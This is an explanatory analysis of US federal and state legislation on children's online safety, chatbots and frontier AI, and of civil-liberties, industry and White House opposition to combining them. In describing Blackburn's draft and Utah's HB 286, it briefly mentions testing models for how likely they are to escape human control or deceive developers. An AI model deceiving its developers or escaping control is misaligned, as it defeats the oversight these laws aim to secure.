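# Do civil-liberties objections make child online-safety bills risky allies for AI-risk advocates?

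## What do civil-liberties groups object to in child online-safety bills?

AI-risk advocates mainly want to prevent catastrophic harm from the most advanced AI systems, but some have backed US bills that also restrict what children can do online. Civil-liberties groups, which defend free expression and privacy, have fought many such child-safety measures for years. The question is whether combining both subjects in one bill brings AI rules new opponents, unwanted provisions and lawsuits under the First Amendment, which protects free speech.

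A frontier-AI measure is a rule for developers of the most capable models. For example, California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and refrain from punishing whistleblowers. A child online-safety bill regulates online services or chatbots to protect minors. The best known is the Kids Online Safety Act (KOSA), by Senators Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat. A combined bill, such as Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, contains both kinds of rule. SB 53 applies to companies and their models regardless of users' ages. KOSA gives minors protections that adults do not get, so a service has to know, or guess, which users are children. Much of the civil-liberties case against such bills stems from this need to identify children.

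KOSA exists in two versions. The Senate version would give platforms a duty of care toward users under 17, meaning a legal duty to take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. The harms include suicide, eating disorders, sexual exploitation, bullying and substance abuse, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Commerce Advances Kids' Online Safety Bills* (2026). The House put its version into a package of smaller bills, the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act, and left out the duty of care. Platforms would instead have to adopt and enforce "reasonable policies, practices, and procedures" on specified harms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and state attorneys general would enforce the package.

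### Age checks

Age verification means checking a user's age, for example by identity document or face scan, before giving access. Senator Mike Lee's SCREEN Act requires it outright for services with sexually explicit material. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights nonprofit, criticized the bill in a letter to the Senate Commerce Committee, *Concerns with the SCREEN Act, KOSA, the Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). The bill as introduced set no minimum share of explicit content, so a single explicit item could require Reddit or Discord to verify its users' ages, and asking them to confirm that they are adults would not be enough. EFF also objected that the bill singles out traffic from virtual private networks, which many people use to protect their privacy.

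KOSA is the harder case because its text disclaims any requirement to verify ages. Before the House vote, EFF explained to its supporters why it expects age checks anyway. The House version requires special settings, messaging limits and parental tools for anyone a service "knows or should have known" is under 17. A company can therefore break the law without knowing that a user is a minor, and courts and regulators decide afterwards what it should have known. Rather than rely on the birth date a user typed in, a cautious company will collect evidence before anyone sues, by asking for a passport or driver's licence, scanning faces, or estimating age from a user's activity. Adults will end up proving their age too, because the company can't identify teenagers without checking everyone.

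In a letter to the House on June 29, 2026, *Oppose the Kids Internet and Digital Safety Act (KIDS Act)* (2026), the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) likewise called age verification the only sure way for a platform to avoid liability under that standard. Its main concern was that adults without valid identification or digital skills would lose access to lawful speech, and that others might avoid sensitive subjects for fear that a data breach would expose what they had read. EFF added that companies that check ages have already suffered breaches.

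The legal half of this argument is sound. The Congressional Research Service expects courts to read "should have known" as covering anything a reasonably diligent person would have learned. The other half predicts how companies would respond, and they could avoid asking anyone's age by giving every user the protective settings. Josh Withrow of the free-market R Street Institute considers that option in *The KIDS Act Is Not All Right* (2026) and dislikes it because it would switch off endless scrolling, autoplay, personalised recommendations and direct messages by default for everyone. EFF wants the same privacy protections for users of all ages. The dispute therefore depends partly on a guess about whether platforms would rather give up those features as defaults or start checking ages. Platforms that earn money from the time people spend on them have an obvious reason to check.

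Supporters of KOSA can point to the disclaimer. They have a stronger reply on pornography. The Supreme Court upheld a similar Texas law in 2025, as the committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, pointed out in August. EFF, the ACLU and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free-speech group, had joined a 2023 brief against the Texas requirement.

EFF and the ACLU attack the House bill's "should have known" standard, which was added late. The March 2026 text covered only services that had actual knowledge of a user's age or wilfully disregarded it, according to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*. Critics thought this too weak, and by June the drafters had replaced it. Child-safety groups are disappointed by a standard that lets companies plead ignorance, but removing that defence gives companies a motive to check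 ages, so it is hard to see a wording that would satisfy both child-safety and civil-liberties groups.

### The duty of care and lawful speech

Civil-liberties groups object that the duty of care gives platforms an incentive to delete helpful discussions. A platform that hosts a forum where teenagers discuss recovering from an eating disorder faces a lawsuit or an investigation if someone claims that the forum contributed to a child's illness. Deleting the forum avoids that risk, but the teenagers lose a source of support. In its letter, EFF predicted that companies would choose deletion and that adults would lose those discussions too. The ACLU argues, about the House text, that automated moderation is crude and that a filter for posts promoting alcohol may also remove posts about recovery from addiction because they use the same words.

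Civil-liberties groups also object to who would enforce the law. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has led coalitions against KOSA, warned that the FTC under President Trump would use a duty of care against material for LGBTQ+ youth. EFF has a similar worry about state attorneys general, who are politicians with their own views of what teenagers should see.

KOSA's supporters answer that the Senate bill regulates products, not speech. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, argues in *Congress Has a Chance to Get Kids' Online Safety Right* that companies would be liable when their products repeatedly steer children towards foreseeable harm, whatever people are allowed to post. By 2024 the sponsors had also revised the bill to tie the duty to "design features". When they reintroduced it in May 2025, they added language to stop the government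 from enforcing the duty on the basis of users' protected speech, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Senate Reintroduces Kids Online Safety Act*.

Neither change won the critics over. The ACLU (2024) replied to the first that the bill defined design features so broadly that platforms would still censor content, likely including material on sexual health, gender identity and help with eating disorders. EFF wrote in 2026 that disclaimers and exceptions leave the practical effect unchanged, which seems too sweeping. The 2025 language gives a platform a real defence against an official who dislikes certain opinions. It does much less to stop a nervous company from removing a forum before any official has looked at it, which was always the more likely route to censorship. KOSA has never been in force, so both sides are predicting its effects.

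The House went further and removed the duty altogether. The R Street Institute credited House Republicans for that, and EFF called the change significant, but both still opposed the bill. EFF's remaining complaint was that platforms would need policies on the "sale or use" of drugs, alcohol, tobacco and gambling, which could cover a 15-year-old's post that a friend is drinking too much. The ACLU thanked the drafters for reducing the harms to privacy and speech but said it could not support the bill until they had fully addressed those harms. This is discouraging for anyone hoping to end civil-liberties opposition with amendments, because the critics got their most prominent demand and still urged a no vote.

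The concession also lost support on the other side. In Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn & Blumenthal Statement on House Passage of the KIDS Act* (2026), the two sponsors said that without the duty of care technology companies would go on treating children as profit centres while parents "pick up the pieces". Bereaved parents made this case in person at the Senate committee's meeting in August, where they held up pictures of their dead children (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, spoke there of young people in Washington state who died of fentanyl poisoning after buying pills from dealers on Snapchat. She argued that companies make design choices that expose children to such dangers, and that only a legal duty will make them choose differently.

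R Street's objection to what remains of KOSA is less about censorship than about Congress designing products. It argues that a law that dictates default settings makes services worse for everybody and does little for children. David Inserra of the libertarian Cato Institute is closer to EFF's position. He told Liu's publication that the Senate bill lets the government define protected speech as dangerous to minors.

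### Chatbots and parental controls

Lawmakers have extended the same methods to AI. The GUARD Act, by Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, would ban anyone under 18 from using AI companions, which are chatbots that simulate friendship or another emotional relationship. It would also set criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, as families who blame chatbots for a child's death or self-harm watched. In Fox News' *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley described a fierce last-minute industry lobbying campaign against it.

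The original bill could have covered nearly every chatbot and even search engines that use AI. After criticism, lawmakers narrowed the ban to companion chatbots. EFF acknowledged that this addressed some of its broadest concerns but continued to oppose the bill, because a company that must exclude minors has to check every user's age. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *The GUARD Act would sacrifice privacy and parental rights* criticises the criminal standard as vague and argues that parents should decide whether their children use companion chatbots. It also objects to a rule that chatbots must tell users every 30 minutes that they are not human. Such rules raise concerns about compelled speech, which is speech the government requires, because the First Amendment limits it.

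Cruz's CHATBOT Act, which he wrote with Democrats including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, would let teenagers use chatbots with a parent's consent. Companies would have to offer "family accounts" that let parents oversee a child's activity, and notify those parents if the child appeared suicidal. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation*, Cruz presented the bill as putting parents in charge.

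EFF thinks the bill takes the decision away from families. Under the version EFF reviewed, which predates the committee's amendments, parents could see a full record of a teenager's conversations, and every provider would have to build the same monitoring system for an 8-year-old and a 17-year-old. Those archives would attract hackers, identity thieves and people looking for evidence in lawsuits. EFF also pointed out that no law requires a parent's permission before a 17-year-old borrows a library book or types the same question into Google. In *The Senate's CHATBOT Act could undermine privacy and free speech*, the Reason Foundation again focuses on products, objecting that Congress would freeze one design into law and assume it suits every service. Neither group has much of an answer to the case that most moves the bill's supporters, in which a suicidal teenager's parents learn of the conversations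 too late.

Civil-liberties groups do not all agree about chatbots. Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would ban advertising to minors through chatbots and, as amended, stop chatbots from keeping a minor's personal information for more than 30 days without a parent's consent. EFF opposes the bill. It supports the limits on the use of chat logs but wants them to cover all ages, and it fears that a clause on testing for "harm to users" would lead companies to collect more data from children. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) endorsed the bill in March. EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026) welcomes the bill's progress but regrets that the committee removed individuals' right to sue. The ACLU's June letter discusses KOSA and the SCREEN Act but not the package's chatbot provisions, so EFF's views on chatbots should not be taken as the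 ACLU's.

### What the opposition has achieved

In July 2024 the Senate passed KOSA, together with a children's privacy bill, by 91 votes to 3, days after the ACLU brought more than 300 students to Capitol Hill to lobby against it. House leaders never held a vote. According to IAPP's *US Senate committee renews children's online safety debate*, one of the main obstacles was a perception that parts of KOSA affected First Amendment rights. The bill's failure in the House, where a few leaders could keep it off the floor, is the opposition's clearest success.

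The 2026 record is more mixed. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of June 29, 2026* (2026) gives the roll call for the KIDS Act.

| Date | Bill | Vote | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 30, 2026 | GUARD Act | Senate Judiciary Committee, 22–0 (Fox News) | Sent to the full Senate |
| June 29, 2026 | KIDS Act | House, 267–117 (House Republican Cloakroom) | Sent to the Senate |
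| August 5, 2026 | KOSA, CHATBOT Act, Youth AI Privacy Act and a bill on AI toys | Senate Commerce Committee, voice vote (Senate Commerce Committee) | Sent to the full Senate |
| August 5, 2026 | SCREEN Act | Senate Commerce Committee, 15–13 (Senate Commerce Committee) | Needs a new vote, because too few members attended in person |

House leaders used a fast procedure that requires two-thirds of the votes cast, in this case 256, so the bill would have failed that day if twelve supporters had switched sides. Democrats voted 104 to 85 in favor, and 32 Republicans voted no. Fight for the Future says its campaigns against these and other internet bills have produced more than 400,000 calls and emails to Congress.

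The 117 no votes can't all be counted as support for EFF's position, because some of the resistance came from people who wanted a tougher law. Earlier in June, the National Center on Sexual Exploitation's (NCOSE) *House Should Reject KIDS Act That Benefits Big Tech, Not Kids* (2026) urged the House to reject the package and reported that 44 state attorneys general also opposed it. NCOSE objected that the bill did little for children and restricted the states through preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law on the same subject. The text that passed overrides only state laws that conflict with it. Industry has lobbied too, and in August a trade association whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon opposed KOSA and both Senate chatbot bills.

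Civil-liberties objections have had little visible effect in the Senate. KOSA had 75 cosponsors by August, and it left committee without a recorded vote against it. But the SCREEN Act divided the committee along party lines, and Cantwell said she could not support it as written. Disagreement between the chambers is holding KOSA back. The House removed the duty of care that civil-liberties groups had attacked for years, and Blackburn told the committee that the Senate "cannot and will not accept" the result.

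The full Senate does not appear to have voted on the four bills as of early December 2026. CT Mirror had warned in August that the calendar left only a few weeks in September and a short session after the November elections. Any bill that the two chambers have not passed in identical form lapses when the new Congress meets in January 2027, and its sponsors must start again.

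## What happened when senators put child safety and frontier AI in one package?

Blackburn also tried to pass KOSA as part of a much larger AI bill. She published a summary of her TRUMP AMERICA AI Act in December 2025 and a 291-page discussion draft in March 2026, promising to protect the "4 Cs" of children, creators, conservatives and communities. *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, called the draft the most comprehensive federal AI legislation yet proposed.

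### What the bill combined

The December version had frontier-AI measures much like those in California's SB 53. According to the *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office, the bill would have required large developers to write and follow protocols for managing catastrophic risk, publish reports on their models and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. Their employees could have reported safety incidents to the department anonymously. The bill would also have overridden state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and the Energy Department would have tested advanced models.

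By March, only the testing was left. The Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft, *Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence by Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos*, sets strict testing rules for any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Before releasing such a model, a developer would have to join the testing program and hand over whatever the department requested, which could include code, training data and the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Fines would start at $1 million a day. Testers would estimate how likely a model was to escape human control, deceive its developers or become a weapon for a foreign adversary.

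However, the draft sets no passing score, so a company that took part and supplied the material could release a model that had done badly. The department would use the results to recommend a permanent oversight system to Congress, and would also draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalization.

| Subject | December 2025 summary | March 2026 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic-risk protocols and incident reports | Required | Absent |
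| State rules on catastrophic risk | Overridden | No equivalent clause |
| Energy Department testing before release | Required | Required |
| KOSA's duty of care | Included | Included |
| Chatbots and minors | Unspecified requirements | GUARD Act, with age checks for nearly all chatbots |
| Section 230 | Narrowed | Repealed |
| Use of copyrighted work to train AI | Right to sue if used without consent | Unauthorized use is not "fair use" |

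While the frontier AI part shrank, some of the most disputed internet provisions grew. The updated plan would end Section 230, the 1996 law that shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) noted that this went a step further than the reforms in the December version.

The draft also included the version of the GUARD Act from before the Judiciary Committee narrowed it. Under that version, anyone who wanted to use a general-purpose chatbot, even for help with a spreadsheet, would need an account and proof of age. On the day the law took effect, companies would have to freeze all existing accounts until their owners proved their age with a government ID or other reliable evidence. Entering a birth date would not be enough.

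Other titles would let individuals sue AI developers for harm, require audits for political bias and make companies report jobs lost to AI. The NO FAKES Act, also in the draft, would give people rights over digital copies of their voice and appearance.

### Who endorsed it

On April 22, 2026, Senator Marsha Blackburn's office published *Blackburn Announces Growing Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, a list of the bill's supporters. It includes statements from four groups concerned with AI risk: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and Encode AI.

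Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Network was the most specific, praising the Energy Department's testing, the collection of data on loss-of-control incidents and the permanent authorization of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI picked out the provisions on model evaluation, accountability and effects on workers, which he called "a strong starting point for bipartisan negotiation". Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI credited Blackburn with taking AI's national-security stakes seriously. ARI's president, Brad Carson, wrote more generally of a rulebook that put families and workers first.

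None of the four mentioned KOSA, age checks or Section 230. It would be unfair to count them as supporters of ID checks for chatbots, and Steinhauser's wording in particular suggests that his group expected the text to change. But Blackburn's office presented them as supporters of the whole Act, and a civil-liberties campaigner who looks up the bill's backers will find their names.

### The case for combining the subjects

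The Senate passed KOSA almost unanimously in 2024, so attaching a frontier-AI measure to it could win that measure support that might otherwise take years to build. Parents who have lost a child can fill a committee room and tell senators what happened, while the danger of a model escaping human control is abstract and mostly in the future. Maurine Molak of ParentsSOS, whose son David died at 16, endorsed Blackburn's draft because it combined KOSA with protections from AI.

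The conservative Institute for Family Studies' *Four Cheers for the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act* argues for the bill on electoral grounds, reporting that Trump voters in red states say they would switch to candidates who want to safeguard children from AI and who oppose favors to the industry, such as preemption. People often don't vote as they say they will, and the institute was campaigning for the bill. The finding also concerns children's safety, so it is weak evidence of whether those voters care about testing frontier models. Even so, a Republican senator who fears losing those voters has a reason to support a package that combines child safety with frontier-model testing.

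Combining the two issues also brought in allies whom AI-risk advocates would struggle to recruit on their own. *Blackburn Unveils National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, lists the first endorsers as Steve Bannon and Mike Davis, two prominent supporters of President Trump. By April the list included Concerned Women for America, the Motion Picture Association and the record industry. The Alliance for a Better Future, which campaigns for AI guardrails, argued that no other proposal was as well placed "to command the broad coalition a national standard requires". It is hard to think of another bill requiring model testing that all these groups would support.

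A broad coalition also helps block legislation its members oppose. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, and Bannon credited Blackburn with leading that fight. AI-risk advocates wanted to keep state laws on frontier AI, and those laws were much safer with child-safety groups and musicians also opposing the ban. On this view, refusing to help those groups with their own bills would be shortsighted.

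The main argument against combining the two is that AI-risk advocates would have little control over the result. Blackburn has spent years on KOSA, and her presentation of the draft reflects her priorities. *Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) lists the testing program last under "Protecting Communities", after job reports and data centers' electricity costs. KOSA had ample Senate support without any frontier provisions, so its sponsors could drop them without losing much. The protocols and incident reports had already been cut by March, a month before the four groups gave their endorsements.

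### What the critics objected to

Free-speech critics concentrated on the internet provisions. In *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is Every Bit As Bad*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason* about the December summary, Brown (2025) attacked KOSA, the changes to Section 230, the bias audits and a ban on large platforms distributing sexual material "harmful to minors", which she feared could reach novels with gay or transgender characters. She also quoted Mike Masnick of the technology blog *Techdirt*, who argued that a duty of care for AI developers would invite a lawsuit whenever someone involved in a bad event had used an AI tool, and that only a few giant companies could afford to defend themselves. Brown's long list of complaints does not include the catastrophic-risk protocols or the Energy Department's tests.

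The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank that receives funding from technology companies, argued for separating the subjects. Its *AI and Kids' Safety Need Separate Solutions, Not New Problems* says that KOSA "does not belong in a national AI framework" and that bundling it with unrelated proposals prevents proper debate. ITIF likes some of KOSA, including its parental controls and transparency rules, but thinks the duty of care may violate the First Amendment. It also warns that age checks would deter adults from using chatbots, because they would fear that companies could link private conversations to their real identities. ITIF's funders would benefit from weaker liability rules, but its privacy argument is much the same as EFF's. ITIF did not object to testing frontier models.

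Removing the child-safety and platform provisions would remove most of what these critics disliked, but it would not satisfy the Cato Institute. Writing for Cato, Kevin Frazier and Jennifer Huddleston called the draft "a kitchen sink of internet and AI regulation", according to AlterNet's *'Make users numb': Trump bill slammed as dangerous by right-wing think tank*. They also object to the AI rules because they want the government to keep its light-touch approach.

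The sharpest attack on the frontier provisions was *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank. The foundation supports CAISI and voluntary testing but opposes making tests a condition of release. It pointed out that the Energy Department would have 90 days to build a program that partly duplicated CAISI's work, with no new money. It also feared that foreign spies would steal any model weights the department held. Hackers breached the department 159 times between 2010 and 2014, and in July 2025 hackers got into a Kansas City plant that makes most of the non-nuclear parts of US nuclear weapons.

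The security objection is serious for AI-risk advocates, because a stolen model could cause the harm they want to prevent. Congress could answer it by having the tests run on the developer's own computers, and the draft allows but does not require the department to ask for weights. The think tank's wider objection to compulsory testing is harder to answer, and it would apply equally to a bill with no child-safety provisions. The think tank treated the draft's age checks as a side issue, calling them a worthwhile idea that needed better privacy protection.

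The reaction to the draft is therefore poor evidence of how much damage civil-liberties objections do on their own. The Foundation for American Innovation thought the copyright title might be the most serious problem, since it would require a license for any copyrighted material in training data. The White House wanted to leave the licensing question to the courts. A bill that combined only KOSA and model testing would have had fewer opponents.

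### The June trade

In June 2026 Blackburn was negotiating a different package with the White House. Axios' *Scoop* reported that the administration would support some technology bills if Congress overrode some state AI laws. Blackburn's spokesperson listed the Senate version of KOSA, the NO FAKES Act and age verification requirements, but not the Energy Department's testing program, which the AI Policy Network had praised in April. Trump had just signed an executive order providing for voluntary testing of frontier models, so the White House had little need to bargain over testing.

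Free-speech groups objected quickly. The Next Web's *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety* quoted FIRE's warning that the bills together "would fundamentally change the internet as we know it". In *A Pyrrhic Bargain on AI Preemption*, Loesel (2026) reported that the package might also include the App Store Accountability Act, which would make app stores check every user's age. Loesel works at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank that wants relief from state AI laws, but he urged the White House to reject the deal because people would have to prove their age even to download a weather app or a Bible. He wanted Congress to consider each bill separately.

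Meta also changed its position that month. In a June 17 statement, Fight for the Future said the company had dropped its opposition to KOSA the day before. The statement is quoted in The Nexus of Privacy's *KOSA, the KIDS Act, AI, Bad Internet Bills*, an activist's guide to the legislation. The group linked the change to reports that KOSA would be packaged with preemption and the app-store bill, both of which Meta had lobbied for. This is an opponent's account of Meta's motives, and a trade association that includes Meta still opposed KOSA in August. But the explanation is plausible. Age checks by app stores would shift work from Meta to Apple and Google, and Meta might accept KOSA to get rid of the dozens of state AI laws it faces.

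Under this trade, child-safety groups would get KOSA, musicians and actors would get the NO FAKES Act, and the White House and the industry would get preemption. AI-risk advocates could lose state frontier laws such as SB 53 and get no federal measure to replace them, a danger that has little to do with civil-liberties groups. The groups that helped defeat preemption in 2025 would also have less reason to fight it once they had what they wanted, although The Nexus of Privacy cites an Axios report that children's online-safety groups were uncomfortable with the idea.

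How much AI-risk advocates would lose depends on how the preemption is worded. Blackburn's office said the package was not "blanket pre-emption", and Loesel described "subject-matter" preemption, under which states could no longer regulate the topics the package covered. If those topics were children's safety, digital replicas and age checks, SB 53 would probably survive. Adding a frontier-AI title could put SB 53 at risk, because catastrophic risk would become a covered topic. Blackburn's December summary had paired federal protocols with an override of state rules in this way. AI-risk advocates would need to be sure the federal rules were at least as strong as the state ones before asking for a place in the package.

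The White House's broader March framework, as Latham & Watkins describe it, would stop states from regulating AI development at all but let them apply general child-protection laws to AI. Child-safety groups would keep much of their state protection, while AI-risk advocates would lose most of theirs. FIRE and Loesel opposed the June package for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk, but if they had helped to stop a deal on the White House's terms, they would have protected SB 53.

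### Separate negotiations

In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had already released a different draft in early June. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* from Trahan's office, the first title deals with frontier AI and defines terms such as "catastrophic risk", "critical safety incident" and "independent verification organization". The draft would require certain developers to address risks before releasing a model and would give CAISI a permanent legal basis.

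The draft would also override state AI laws for three years. The Nexus of Privacy notes that this applies only to laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. The effect on most state AI laws would be modest, but laws like SB 53 are the most likely to be covered. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Other groups wanted states to remain free to regulate. Axios took the White House's talks with Blackburn as a sign that the Obernolte–Trahan bill was unlikely to be the main vehicle for AI policy in this Congress.

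In the Senate, Ted Cruz separated the two subjects. He had scheduled an AI markup (a committee session for amending and voting on bills) before the August recess, but he canceled it and said he wanted to focus on child safety. The committee then approved KOSA and the chatbot bills in August. By September Cruz was working with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats.

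*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarized a Reuters report on the terms. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. The senators had not settled how much power the government would have or who would run the tests, and they had not published any text.

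These terms go further than anything in Blackburn's March draft, which would have let a company release a model whatever its test results. Evidently, a frontier measure could get the majority leader's attention without KOSA's popularity. The duty of care shares its name with KOSA's, but it gives companies no reason to delete posts or check ages, so EFF's and the ACLU's main complaints about the child-safety bills would not apply to it.

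Even with the subjects separated, the senators' bill would still override state AI laws, so AI-risk advocates would have to decide whether the federal rules were worth losing the state laws they replaced. In exchange, they would at least get a frontier-AI measure, which Blackburn's office had not listed among the terms in June.

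## Who opposed the state bills that combined the two?

In early 2026, state legislators proposed much smaller combinations than Blackburn's. According to Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety*, bills in Illinois, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah covered both catastrophic harm and harm to children, and built on the frontier-AI laws that California and New York enacted in 2025. None of the four appears to have become law. Their known opponents were technology trade associations, a few free-market think tanks and, in Utah, the White House. There is no sign that EFF or the ACLU fought any of them, but both groups can stay out of a state fight without approving of the bill.

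### What Utah's bill required

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, introduced Utah's HB 286. The amended text, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), places most of its duties on "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had at least $500 million in revenue the previous year.

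Each would have had to publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks. The bill defined these as foreseeable risks that a model would contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying over $1 billion of property. The model might do so by helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Most of this matches California's SB 53, often word for word.

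The addition was a child protection plan, in which a company states how it will limit its chatbots' risks to minors. A large frontier developer would have needed one if it ran a chatbot with at least a million monthly users that was likely to attract minors. The plan would have had to address the risk that the chatbot would treat a minor in a way that would count as intentionally or recklessly causing death, injury or severe emotional distress if a human did it. A companion-chatbot company that built its product on another firm's model would not have needed a plan.

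The Utah bill would have required developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments before releasing a new model, and to report safety incidents to the state's AI office within 15 days. If a catastrophic-risk incident threatened imminent death or serious injury, they would have had 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Fines could have reached $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers.

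HB 286 did not require age checks or parental consent, and it did not ban minors from anything. A company could tell whether the bill applied to its chatbot without knowing any user's age, which avoided the problem that EFF and the ACLU see in KOSA's "should have known" standard. A company had to report a child safety incident only after discovering it, so it had, if anything, a reason not to look too closely at who its users were.

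Some civil-liberties objections would still apply. A company might include age checks in its plan and would then have to carry them out. It might also make its chatbot avoid painful subjects for fear of causing "severe emotional distress". But the fines were for failing to publish or follow a plan, failing to report, or misleading the public, not for causing distress, so the pressure to censor would be much weaker than under KOSA's duty of care.

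### How it died

The House committee hearing on January 27, 2026 gives the fullest picture of who supported and opposed the bill. Fiefia presented it with the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that works on catastrophic risk. The Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026) list seven speakers in favor, six of them from parents' and child-safety organizations such as Utah Parents United and the Digital Childhood Institute. The two speakers against it represented the trade association TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank that favors light regulation. No one spoke on behalf of EFF or the ACLU. The committee approved the bill 8–0, with two members absent.

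*Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments*, a bill-tracking page from WritingPartners, also lists the Libertas Institute, a libertarian group in Utah, as an opponent. The only free-speech argument on record came from Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute, who also criticized Blackburn's draft. He told Deseret News (2026) that Fiefia's AI bills could raise First Amendment concerns by controlling what information people can get from AI. His objection fits Fiefia's separate chatbot bill better than HB 286, which let companies decide what their chatbots say.

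On February 12 the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican leader of the state Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The letter gave no legal reasoning. A source told Axios that White House officials had spent two weeks urging Fiefia to drop the bill and had offered no changes that would make it acceptable.

The full House never voted on the bill. The Better Utah Institute, a progressive group that supported it, says the House sent it back to the Rules Committee on March 3, and the session closed three days later. House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News that the bill "went well beyond protecting kids" into regulation that lawmakers needed more time to consider. Cullimore objected that it was an attempt to shape the technology itself rather than a particular product. He had made a similar objection in January, before the letter,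 so the White House may have strengthened doubts Utah's leaders already had.

Both men objected to the frontier-AI half of HB 286. Utah's leaders backed HB 438, another Fiefia bill, which dealt only with chatbots. It would require companies to get a minor's consent before using the minor's data, and would prohibit answers that encourage self-harm or illegal activity. HB 438 regulates what chatbots may tell people far more directly than HB 286 did, so the leaders preferred the bill that gives free-speech groups more to object to.

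Nine parents whose children had died or been harmed after heavy use of AI-driven platforms asked state leaders to reconsider HB 286. One of them, Jennie DeSerio, lost her son to suicide after TikTok filled his feed with videos about it. To these parents, the AI-risk advocates were the risky allies, because a child-safety measure had failed over a dispute about frontier models.

### The child-safety exemption

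President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws and called for federal preemption, but it exempted "child safety protections" from that call. This gave AI-risk advocates an obvious reason to add child-safety provisions to their bills. In 2025 the Secure AI Project had co-sponsored SB 53, which had no such provisions. In 2026 it promoted bills in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska that combined AI risk and child safety.

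Andrew Doris, an analyst at the group, made the argument openly to a Tennessee advisory council in April. According to StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026), he said the state's bill fell within the exemption because it dealt with child safety and transparency and did not dictate how companies build models. The order is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since protecting children is popular and Fiefia had met parents whose children had formed deep attachments to chatbots. A January poll for the Secure AI Project and Encode AI found that over 90% of Utah voters supported every part of HB 286, though both groups were campaigning for such laws.

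The exemption did not help in Utah because it concerned which state laws the administration wanted overridden. It did not stop officials from pressing fellow Republicans to drop a bill before it became law. It is also unclear whether a child protection plan would protect the catastrophic-risk rules in the same bill, since a court or a hostile official could treat the two parts separately, as Schultz did.

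The White House seems to have been more accommodating in Tennessee. Doris said that the White House had reviewed the bill and that the sponsors had included its feedback, although StateScoop could not establish which changes the White House had requested. The amendments limited the bill to frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue and to chatbots with at least a million monthly users, narrowed the definition of catastrophic risk, replaced full internal disclosures with public summaries, and exempted academic research. Utah's bill already had nearly all of these limits when the White House called it unfixable, so the wording of the two bills probably does not explain why the White House treated them differently.

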